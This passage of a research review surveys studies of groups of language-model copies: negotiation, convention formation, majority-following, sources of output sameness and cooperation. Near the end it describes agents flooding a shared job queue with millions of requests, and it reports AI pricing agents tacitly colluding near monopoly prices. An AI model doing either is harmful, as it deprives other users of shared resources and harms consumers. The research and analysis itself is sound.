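People and GPT-4o got similar totals in different ways. People tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips. The models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and the other copies usually accepted. Suppose you and another player both value a green chip at 50 cents, but you value a blue chip at 20 cents and the other player values it at 90. If you swap one blue chip for one green, you gain 30 cents and the other player gains 40. If you give two blue chips for one green, the total gain doubles to $1.40, but you get only 10 cents of it. The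 models' early trades also often left them without the chips they needed for better trades later.

Even agents that know what the other side wants can fail to use that knowledge. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The agents had to settle ten terms, including price, interior, warranty and delivery date, and each had its own randomly chosen priorities. In some conditions, one or both agents also received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. For example, a seller that learns how much the buyer wants an extended warranty could offer one in return for a higher price.

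The agents understood this information. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers identified the seller's main priorities with more than 70 percent accuracy. But the seller did worse when only it had the information than when neither side did. Its average result fell from 0.446 to 0.402, on a scale where 0 is walking away and 1 is its ideal deal. The buyer's result, on its own scale, rose from 0.650 to 0.719.

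Sellers mostly used what they knew to accommodate the buyer. When the two sides wanted different options, such as different interiors, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave way on the car model or interior got almost nothing in return, since the final price differed by less than $1,000 depending on which side had conceded. The first price proposed predicted the final price much better than either side's concern about price did.

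Two copies can reach a deal without much strategy when one names a figure and both make small adjustments around it. The same model played both sides, so its behavior must have depended on its role. It tended to accommodate as a seller and hold back as a buyer, which fits the high buyer shares that Liang and Xu found for Qwen.

The agents' deals were no more efficient when they had to plan a trade before each offer by writing down something to concede and something to demand in return. Accommodating sellers didn't guarantee an agreement either. In the main experiment, 12 to 22 percent of negotiations ended without a deal, even though any contract within both agents' permitted limits would have been at least as good for each as walking away.

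### What happens when the prompts differ

Copies of a model don't always agree on similar prices, even when they share a prompt. In the house experiment by Shah and colleagues, the middle half of the models' prices spanned $1,400 to $2,000 in the free-text format, compared with $1,000 to $1,700 for people. The paper lists separate figures for buyers and sellers even though each deal has only one price, so small differences mean little. There is no sign that the models were more consistent than people.

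Negotiations often break down when agents running the same model get different instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents all ran GPT-4o mini at a low sampling temperature and took part in 180,098 negotiations.

The agents reached a deal in 75 percent of negotiations over the price of a used table, 68 percent over a chair, 69 percent over an employment contract and 63 percent over a rental contract. The average length ranged from 7.4 messages for the table to 19.9 for the rental contract. In the table negotiations, the least successful agent reached a deal 9 percent of the time and the most successful 96 percent. Each prompt began by telling the model to pretend that it had never learned anything about negotiation, which may have weakened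 any habits the copies would otherwise have shared.

Friendly and empathetic agents reached more deals, while assertive ones had longer conversations that broke down more often. When assertive agents did reach a deal, they got better terms. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt said that only winning mattered. Other agents often walked away from it, so it gained little overall.

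The competition had no human negotiators for comparison, but *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026) compared agents with people. Participants wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold a used car, with a bargaining range of $18,000 to $22,000, while other people negotiated over the same car directly. If anything, outcomes varied more among the agents than among the people, and the agents' outcomes depended on who had written their instructions. The writers' personal characteristics explained about 17 percent of the variation, although the agents had no access to them and every writer had the same financial goal.

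## How do groups of identical agents settle on one choice?

Some group decisions involve no conflict. Drivers, for example, don't care which side of the road they use as long as everyone uses the same one. Copies of a model can agree on such a choice in two ways. They may all prefer the same option from the start, or they may start out divided and follow each other until one option takes over. The result can look the same either way, but it is easier to predict when the copies share a preference from the start and easier to steer when they follow each other.

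### The naming game

The standard experiment is the naming game, in which a group has to arrive at a common name through meetings between two members at a time. According to *Detection of communities with Naming Game-based methods*, Luc Steels developed the original to test whether a language can organize itself, and Baronchelli and colleagues published a simpler version in 2006. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) gives its rules:

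1. Every agent starts with an empty list of words.
2. At each step, the program picks two agents at random, a speaker and a listener.
3. The speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
4. If the listener already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it to its list.

Suppose agent 1 invents F and says it to agent 2, who adds it to its list of words. Agent 3 then invents J and says it to agent 2, who now has both words. If agent 2 next says F to agent 1, they match, so agent 2 deletes J and only agent 3 still has it. In a large group, many words are in use at first, matches between pairs gradually reduce their number, and then one word quickly spreads to the whole group. The number of interactions needed grows roughly as N^(3/2), where N is the number of agents, so a group four times as large needs about eight times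 as many.

Groups of people can also settle on one choice. In laboratory experiments that Centola and Baronchelli published in 2015, participants interacted with one partner at a time and never saw the whole group, yet a shared naming convention always formed. In a 2018 experiment, Centola and colleagues added people who always insisted on a different name. These committed minorities could overturn the convention once they made up 21 to 25 percent of the group.

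### Copies of a model in the naming game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) reports the main experiment with language models. Each group had 24 copies of Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At each step, two randomly chosen copies each picked one of ten letters at the same time. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy saw its last five interactions and the points it had earned in them. The prompt described a game between two players and didn't mention a larger group, so nothing in it rewarded agreement across the population.

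Every model's groups settled on a single letter, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so by round 15. Groups of 200 agreed in a similar number of rounds, though larger groups have more interactions per round. Groups that chose from all 26 letters also reached agreement.

Some of the ten letters won much more often than others, even though the letters are interchangeable and should win equally often. The letters that won most often differed between models. The order of the list can't explain this, because every copy saw the letters in a new random order each time. In some cases, individual copies favored a letter from the start. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A on their first move, and A always won. But with ten letters that didn't include A, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant preference on their first move, and their groups still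 settled on certain letters more often than others.

### How neutral agents produce a biased group

To find the source of this collective bias, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 first moves, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 percent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip. After one interaction, it nearly always repeated its letter if it had matched its partner's and switched if it hadn't, but its choices were still balanced overall.

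The bias appeared in the third interaction. Copies that had failed to match twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8 percent of the time. If the letters were interchangeable, copies with the mirror-image history (Q against M, then M against Q) would have chosen Q equally often, but they did so only 45.1 percent of the time. Across the most common histories, copies chose M 56.3 percent of the time. Copies then met partners playing M more often, matched on it more often and repeated it, until M became the dominant choice.

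Each copy has the group's bias but shows it only after certain sequences of events, so it is slightly misleading to say that the group has a bias its members lack. Researchers can reveal the bias by giving a copy an invented history, but not by asking for its first choice.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used this idea to study much larger groups. They measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, then simulated agents that followed those probabilities. They tested eleven pairs of words on four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B). Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. For the pair "her" and "his", the four models had nearly identical first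 choices, yet QwQ groups and Phi-4 groups tended to settle on "her", while GPT-4o groups and Llama groups tended to settle on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. A few lucky early matches can decide which word wins in a small group, but they average out in a large one, where the slight asymmetry in how agents respond to their histories decides the outcome instead. With one pair of words, the favored word won 63 percent of runs in the smallest GPT-4o groups that the paper illustrates and every run in the largest. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

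The result may not be a convention, since a convention is usually supposed to be arbitrary, meaning that the group could have settled on something else. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that above the threshold size, groups with the same starting conditions never reach the alternative, even when it would be stable once reached.

### Do the models just recognize the game?

The models' training data presumably includes the literature on coordination games, so they might be reproducing a published result. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed 14 models the game's instructions and asked what the game resembled. Most models identified it as a coordination game in which a player should repeat a choice that has matched. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the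 experiment's software narrows an agent's options to the last matched word, which makes repetition trivial.

The main answer in Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) is that the models misidentify the game they are in. When asked, every model tested answered as if it had a single opponent. Sticking to the first successful letter is a good strategy against one opponent, but in a group of 24 it could prevent agreement, because different pairs would get stuck on different letters.

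Recognizing a coordination game also gives an agent no reason to choose one letter over another, so it can't easily explain why different models favor different letters. It could explain why agents repeat what worked, so the critique is a good reason not to treat these groups as evidence about people. The critique matters less for predicting what copies of a model will do, since they converge either way.

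### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how stable a convention is. They let a group settle on Q or M, then added agents that always played the other letter. The number needed to overturn the convention depended heavily on which letter the group had settled on. For Llama 3 70B, 2 percent was enough to overturn the weaker letter, or about one agent in a group of 48. Llama 2 groups gave up the stronger letter only when 67 percent of agents opposed it. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed opponents.

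Bin Tareaf ran a similar test on small open-weight models, with committed minorities of 10 to 40 percent. Two models switched at 20 percent, five needed at least 30 percent, and two did not switch at any size tested. No model's threshold fell within the human range of 21 to 25 percent, although that range comes from a single experiment. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite estimates from outside the laboratory that run from 0.3 percent for some linguistic and social changes to 40 percent for gender conventions in corporate leadership.

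### The majority force

In the naming game, an agent sees only the choices of its recent partners. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, *Science Advances*, 2026) studied groups in which agents can see everyone's choice. It tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Half of the agents in a group started with one arbitrary option and half with another. At each step, one agent saw a list of all the others' choices and picked an option. Agents had no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.

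The options were letters such as *k* and *z*, because the models were strongly biased toward "yes" over "no". The study's preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), explains that the software also swapped the two labels at random between steps. A slight bias toward *k* would then help each side equally often, so it couldn't determine the outcome.

In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents always reached full agreement within about ten choices per agent, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*. Groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did and kept fluctuating around an even split.

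One equation describes all ten models. Let *m* be the number of agents with the first option minus the number with the second, divided by the size of the group. It is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for full agreement. The probability that an agent picks the first option is

P = [1 + tanh(βm)] / 2.

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The majority force, β, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent chooses either option with equal probability, and at high values it almost always joins the larger side.

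If we count a choice of the first option as 1 and the second as −1, an agent's average choice is P − (1 − P) = tanh(βm). The majority grows when this average is larger than the current *m* and shrinks when it is smaller. The group stops drifting when

m = tanh(βm).

Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others. An even split (m = 0) is always a solution, but it isn't always stable. When m is small, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so a slight majority grows if β is above 1 and fades if β is below 1. The table shows what happens to a group that starts with a 60–40 split (m = 0.2).

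| Majority force β | Average next choice | Effect on the majority | Where the group settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.16 | shrinks | 50–50 |
| 1.2 | 0.24 | grows | 83–17 |
| 2 | 0.38 | grows | 98–2 |
| 3 | 0.54 | grows | 99.7–0.3 |

A majority force (β) above 1 therefore produces a lasting majority, but full agreement requires a stronger force. At β = 2, about 2 percent of agents disagree at any time. In a group of 50 that is one agent, and chance soon brings the number to zero. In a group of 1,000 it is about 21 agents, who are very unlikely to all join the majority at the same time. The preprint estimates that full agreement requires β to be at least half the natural logarithm of the group's size, N, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. At that value, an agent facing a unanimous group dissents with a probability of 1/(N + 1), or about once in every N choices.

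For most models, the majority force also weakens as the group grows, which limits how many agents can agree. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) gives limits of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 or more for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached agreement at 1,000, the largest size tested, so its limit is unknown. More capable models generally had higher limits, so current ones may coordinate in even larger groups, but the experiment can't confirm this because its models date from 2023 and 2024.

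AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release about the study, compares these limits with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people with whom someone can supposedly maintain relationships without rigid rules. The comparison is weak because Dunbar's number is disputed and concerns social ties, whereas the agents only read a list and picked a letter. Nobody gave people the same task. Öz cautions that people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, none of which the experiment included. De Marzo calls the setup "deliberately minimal" and warns against treating it as evidence that agents can collaborate on complex tasks.

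The prompt may have encouraged conformity by describing the other agents as "all your friends". The researchers tried five versions of the prompt, including one that only mentioned "people", and the most advanced models behaved almost the same way with each.

### Agreement without any interaction

Copies can also make the same choice before seeing what the others are doing. Anthropic reported several examples in August 2026, as part of its argument that agents are "low variance". In one experiment, 30 agents started building a game together at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) called "mvp-game-loop". The agents could have typed almost any name, but by the formula used earlier for focal points, two agents drawn at random from this group would have picked the same one at least 35 percent of the time.

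Without any guidance on the subject, agents in several separate runs of a writing workshop titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". This is stronger evidence of a shared starting bias, because agents in different runs couldn't have copied each other. In a third experiment, agents had to create something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that compiles itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have used their communication channel to divide up the work.

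Matching story titles are harmless, but the same tendency causes problems when agents share a limited resource. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with finite bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that submitted requests 30 times per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

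The agents' sameness may not be the only reason they overloaded the queue. An agent that waits while the others flood the queue gets nothing done, so a group of different models, or of people, might also have overloaded it. Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with either. As a remedy, it suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but it expects the forum's success to depend on the model and the prompt.

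### Telling the two routes apart

A shared starting bias and a tendency to follow the majority lead to different predictions when an experimenter changes the starting conditions.

| Test | Shared starting bias | Following the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ask copies separately | They already agree | They are divided |
| Repeat the experiment with new groups | The same option wins | Either option can win |
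| Start most agents on the less popular option | The group returns to its favorite | The group keeps the majority's option |

The second test isn't reliable by itself. In the simulations by Flint and colleagues, large groups always settled on the same word even when agents were neutral at first, so a predictable winner doesn't prove there was a starting bias.

An apparent starting bias can also come from the way the software presents the options. Bin Tareaf put 24 copies in a naming game with ten names and initially showed every copy the same list. Six of the twelve models reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the software could detect one. In the five cases with complete records, all of the first 20 interactions matched on the first name in the list, so the copies seemed to agree without negotiating.

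Bin Tareaf then gave each copy its own shuffled list. The same five models still settled on the same name as each other, but now took 75 to 129 interactions. They shared a preference for the name itself, and the common list order had let them skip the negotiation they otherwise needed. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, took 14 to 24 times as long as before and reached a convention in only two of three runs. All of these models were still faster than the classical naming game, which took a median of 2,076 interactions.

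It is also possible to measure both forces at once. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added a term *h* to the earlier equation for the model's own preference:

P = [1 + tanh(β(m + h))] / 2.

They estimated β and *h* for nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on 100 pairs of opinions. Most of these opinions matter to people, but the method would also work for arbitrary options such as letters. If β is large and *h* is small, a group can get stuck on the option its members like less. For example, with β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group picks its favorite 69 percent of the time. But if more than about 72 percent of a large group starts with the other option, the equation predicts that the group will settle with 94 percent of agents choosing it.

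In groups of 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B, the starting split affected which of two opinions about gender prevailed. The groups always favored self-identification when they started evenly divided, but nearly always settled on biological sex when 90 percent of the agents started with that view. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, the model's own preference was so strong that every group ended up favoring renewables, whatever the starting split. According to the fitted values, groups could get stuck on the less popular opinion for more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs with Gemma, about 60 percent with Gemini and about 30 percent with GPT-5 mini.

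Temporarily adding agents whose choice is fixed can have the same effect as a lopsided start. A group of 50 switched sides on the gender question when 35 such agents were added, and it did not switch back after they were removed. On the energy question, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

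## Does the sameness come from training data or from post-training?

Copies of a model often make the same choice before seeing what the others do. The cause could be overlapping pretraining text, post-training that narrows a model's range of answers, training on other models' outputs, or identical prompts. The evidence suggests that pretraining makes many models likely to give the same answers, and that post-training makes those answers even more likely. Post-training can also change which answer a model gives most often, which may be why models differ so much in how often they cooperate. However, most of the evidence comes from quizzes and writing tasks, not games.

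### What each source predicts

Two copies of a model share all four sources, so comparing them can't show which source matters. It is more informative to compare models from different developers, or to compare a post-trained model with its base model, which has only been pretrained.

| Source | Copies of one model | Models from different developers |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping pretraining text | Share favorites even as base models | Share many favorites, also as base models |
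| Narrowing in post-training | Match more often than copies of the base model | Match more often if they have the same favorite, and less often if they don't |
| Training on other models' outputs | Match more often if those outputs vary little | Are most alike if they learned from the same model |
| Identical prompts | Match less often when their prompts differ | Match less often when their prompts differ |

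The sources of sameness can also build on each other. For instance, a model trained on another model's answers picks up any narrowing that the other model's post-training caused.

### How similar are different developers' models?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on what people had asked a chatbot, and had each model answer each request 50 times. They used text embeddings to measure how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where identical answers score 1. Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. For pairs of different models, the average was between 0.71 and 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. The researchers did not determine the cause, but said possible causes include pretraining data, post-training and contamination.

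*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that two answers to the same request look similar on this scale even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data scored that high two to three times as often, so the shared request explains much of the similarity but not all of it.

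Some answers are still very common. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85 percent compared time to a river, so two drawn at random would both be about rivers roughly 72 percent of the time. But answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tested, and people might often choose rivers too.

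*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' answers to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's answers do. Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer.

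In a set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random. Having the same developer raised agreement by only 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. In the first set, accuracy mattered more than having the same developer. The regression for that set predicts about 74 percent agreement between two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

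Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Their measure starts from the probability that two models would choose the same option, then adjusts for how accurate they are:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

κ is 0 if two models agree only as often as unrelated models with the same accuracy would, and 1 if they always agree. More accurate models had higher κ values, even when Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models from other developers.

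Overlapping training text is only one possible explanation for these results. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so models trained on different text might still often make the same mistakes. If the official answer is wrong, accurate models will agree on the correct one, and this will be counted as a shared mistake. Many of the models had also been post-trained, so their similarity can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

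### Training text about the games themselves

Pretraining text also includes discussions of the games in these experiments. Most of the models that Barrie and Törnberg tested identified the naming game as a coordination game from its instructions. Models from different developers might therefore play similarly because they learned the same textbook analysis.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares how well base models and their post-trained versions predict people's choices. The post-trained version did better in 57 of 71 comparisons on one-shot games with two options per player. The base model did better in 81 of 94 comparisons on games of the same kinds played over ten rounds. The paper suggests that one-shot games are so common in training text that post-training may reinforce the textbook answers, and that people's one-shot choices may also be closer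 to theory. This explanation is plausible, but it makes an assumption about the training text without measuring it.

Knowing the theory of a game doesn't always determine how a model plays it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a model will have seen both the argument for defecting and a lot of writing that praises cooperation, so post-training could push it toward either one.

### How preference training sharpens a distribution

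Post-training often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training usually comes next. Raters compare answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kind they prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that preference training narrows the range of a model's answers because raters favor familiar text.

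In their theory, the reward for an answer is its actual quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. The number α measures how much raters favor typical text. Training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, and β sets the strength of that penalty. The result is

new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × e^(quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

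If all the answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for each and cancels. Training then amounts to raising the base model's probabilities to the power γ and rescaling them to sum to 1. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

Suppose a base model chooses between two equally good options with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and γ is 3. Cubing these probabilities gives 0.216 and 0.064, and dividing each by their sum gives about 0.77 and 0.23. The probability that two copies choose the same option rises from 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 to about 0.65.

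For two different models, the effect depends on whether both initially give the highest probability to the same option. The last column of the table shows the result when the other model starts with the probabilities reversed.

| Power γ | Probability of the favorite | Match probability, same favorite | Match probability, opposite favorites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
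| 2 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Sharpening therefore always makes copies of a model match more often, but it makes models from different developers more alike only if pretraining had already made the same option the most likely one for each of them.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias with 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The answer more probable under a base model tended to get a higher helpfulness rating, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. These estimates support the assumption that α is positive, but they don't determine γ for any particular model, because β varies and they use the average probability per token, not the probability of the whole answer.

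Preference training can also change which option the model favors if raters think the other one is better. In the example with γ = 3, the option that starts with a probability of 0.4 rises to about 0.69 if it has a quality advantage of twice β. If the options are equally good, as letters are, the more typical one remains the favorite. A developer's idea of good behavior may matter more when the choice is between cooperating and defecting.

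### Comparing base models with their post-trained versions

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) follows Mistral 7B through both stages of post-training. Each version answered 200 questions ten times each, and software grouped answers with similar wording. The base model's ten answers to a question formed 9.28 groups on average, compared with 8.63 after supervised fine-tuning and 8.01 after preference training. The drop is modest, and both stages contributed about equally.

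Other models lose much more variety in the first stage, supervised fine-tuning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two lines of post-trained models, Think and Instruct, on 15 tasks. After this stage, the Think model had lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity and the Instruct model 38 percent. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) also found that outputs in the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 lines were already strikingly similar at this point. But supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models are too varied to begin with, and fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's diversity to bring it closer to the target.

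The narrowing can be extreme when a model has to choose at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that more than 94 percent of calls returned the same option when all options should have been equally likely. For some choices, the gap between the options was more than 14 on a logarithmic scale, which means odds of over a million to one at temperature 1. Raising the temperature to 2 would halve the gap but leave the odds at over a thousand to one. A gap like this could explain why Lee's Claude sellers all opened at the same price despite random sampling.

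Post-training doesn't reduce every kind of variety. Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, had pairs of small open models cooperate, compete or just chat in ten-turn conversations, and scored each conversation from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more varied topics and less repetition. When models talked to copies of themselves, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B outscored their base models in all three settings. When they chatted, for example, Llama's score rose from 0.08 to 0.29 and Mistral's from 0.09 to 0.45. But when different models talked to each other, the instruction-tuned ones used a less varied vocabulary than the base models.

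These mixed results are weak evidence of whether copies would make the same choice in a game, because the scores measure wording and topics, not decisions. Base models also tend to get stuck repeating phrases in long conversations, which would lower their scores even if their decisions were less predictable.

Evidence from Goel and colleagues suggests that post-training makes different developers' models more alike. Among base models, Falcon3 7B had a similarity (κ) of 0.04 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.02 with Mistral 7B. For the instruction-tuned versions, the figures were 0.17 and 0.16. Across their larger set of models, similarity also rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models.

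Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data. Another possible explanation is that post-training sharpened preferences the base models already shared. This would raise Goel and colleagues' measure, which uses the full probabilities, even if no model's top answer changed.

### Does post-training change how copies cooperate?

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, tested this directly in games. For seven lines of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, they compared the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds, seeing at most the last two or the last 40 rounds.

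The table shows average cooperation rates with the longer history, at the payoffs most favorable to cooperation.

| Game | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60% | 43% | 42% |
| Shared resource | 68% | 31% | 24% |
| Donation (a prisoner's dilemma) | 54% | 16% | 12% |
| Volunteering for the group | 81% | 52% | 46% |
| Joining a project that needs enough members | 87% | 81% | 85% |

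Showing post-trained copies 40 rounds of history instead of two also lowered their cooperation, by about 8 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 after further training, compared with 1 for base models. Liu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which one copy responds to a defection by cooperating less, and its partner then cooperates less in response.

Models in each line share the same pretraining, so the drop in cooperation must come from post-training. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* likewise reports that the base version of Llama 3 8B has a stronger tendency to cooperate than the post-trained version.

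However, the base models may have been choosing almost at random. In the donation game, they cooperated 53 to 54 percent of the time whether helping produced a large benefit or a small one. Post-training may therefore have replaced near-random choices with a clear preference for defecting, which would also make copies more alike. Two copies that each cooperated independently 54 percent of the time would match in about half of their decisions, compared with 79 percent if each cooperated 12 percent of the time.

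The effect of post-training varied widely between models. In the public goods game, the step from supervised fine-tuning to further training changed cooperation by less than one point on average, but the standard deviation across the seven model lines was 20 points. In one line that Liu and colleagues followed through more stages, a later round of instruction-following training raised cooperation again. Each base model had only one post-training recipe, so it is hard to know whether these differences come from the recipe or the base model.

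### Learning from other models

Developers can also use one model's answers to train another. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* links the Think model's greater loss of diversity to training on answers from just two teacher models. If different companies use the same teachers, their models could become similar even if their pretraining text has little in common.

Kim and colleagues found one pair of models whose similarity is hard to explain by overlapping training text alone. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had not publicly stated any direct relationship between them. One model might have learned from the other's outputs, or both might come from the same base model, but the answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

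### How much depends on the prompt?

Changing the prompt can bring back much of the variety that post-training removes. *Verbalized Sampling* describes a method that asks a model for several answers and their probabilities instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. The model must therefore still be able to produce less typical answers after post-training, even if it rarely does so when asked for only one.

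A new prompt can move all the copies to the same new answer, so it won't necessarily make them differ. For example, reversing the order of the two actions sharply lowered cooperation between copies of one of the Qwen models Bin Tareaf tested. To test whether identical prompts cause the sameness, an experimenter would have to give each copy a different prompt and check whether they still agree.

### Why coordination might differ from cooperation

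In Affonso's survey, models from seven developers had similar scores on coordination games but very different cooperation rates. Shared pretraining text might have given the models similar focal points, while each company's post-training affected cooperation differently. Affonso considers the last-round cooperation of Anthropic's frontier models consistent with a value instilled by constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns from feedback based on written principles. The sharpening theory also predicts such a difference, because typicality decides between equally good options, while judgments of quality matter more when one option seems better.

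But the pattern has other possible explanations. Coordination games reward all players for the same thing, so competent models should get similar scores however they learned to play. In a dilemma, the best action for a player differs from the best action for the group, so models have more room to differ. Similar scores in coordination games also don't mean that the models chose the same options.

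Developers also differ in their pretraining text and model sizes, not just in their post-training, so Affonso's results can't isolate the effect of post-training.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A better test would apply several post-training recipes to one base model and have the resulting models play the same games. One recipe could use examples written by people, another could use examples written by a single model, and a third could add preference training. The experimenter would then repeat this with a second base model.

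Suppose base models A and B are each post-trained with recipes 1 and 2, so that A1 is model A trained with recipe 1. The recipe matters more than pretraining if A1 plays more like B1 than like A2, and less if A1 plays more like A2. The answer could differ between games. For example, A1 might choose the same focal points as A2 but cooperate about as often as B1. That result would be much stronger evidence for the explanation of Affonso's pattern.

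The test would need both self-play and cross-play, because two models can have the same cooperation rate and still respond differently to a defection. It would also need some games in which each copy gets a differently worded prompt. Base models would be harder to include because they often don't follow instructions. For one-shot games, the experimenter could read the probability each model assigns to each action instead of asking for a written answer.

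## What happens to prices when sellers run different models?

Tacit collusion should be harder when sellers run different models. Sellers that can't communicate have to find a common high price and predict how rivals will respond to a cut, and both are easier if the rivals run the same model. But mixing models could also make collusion easier, if some models tend to hold prices high and others tend to follow. Real competitors will often buy pricing software from different vendors, so experiments with copies of one model could either exaggerate or understate the danger. The most detailed test is Lee's October 2026 study, which is also the source of the four Claude sellers described at the start of this report.

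### Lee's single-model markets

Lee used the cheapest available model from each of four developers: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. All four had reasoning switched off or set to the lowest level. Lee tried eleven combinations of sellers: four markets with a single model, six with two sellers from each of two models, and one with one seller from each model. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds, and the results below come from the last 50 rounds.

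| All four sellers run | Collusion index | Average price | Runs near monopoly profit | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 17 | 19 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 16 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 5 | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 4 | 0 |

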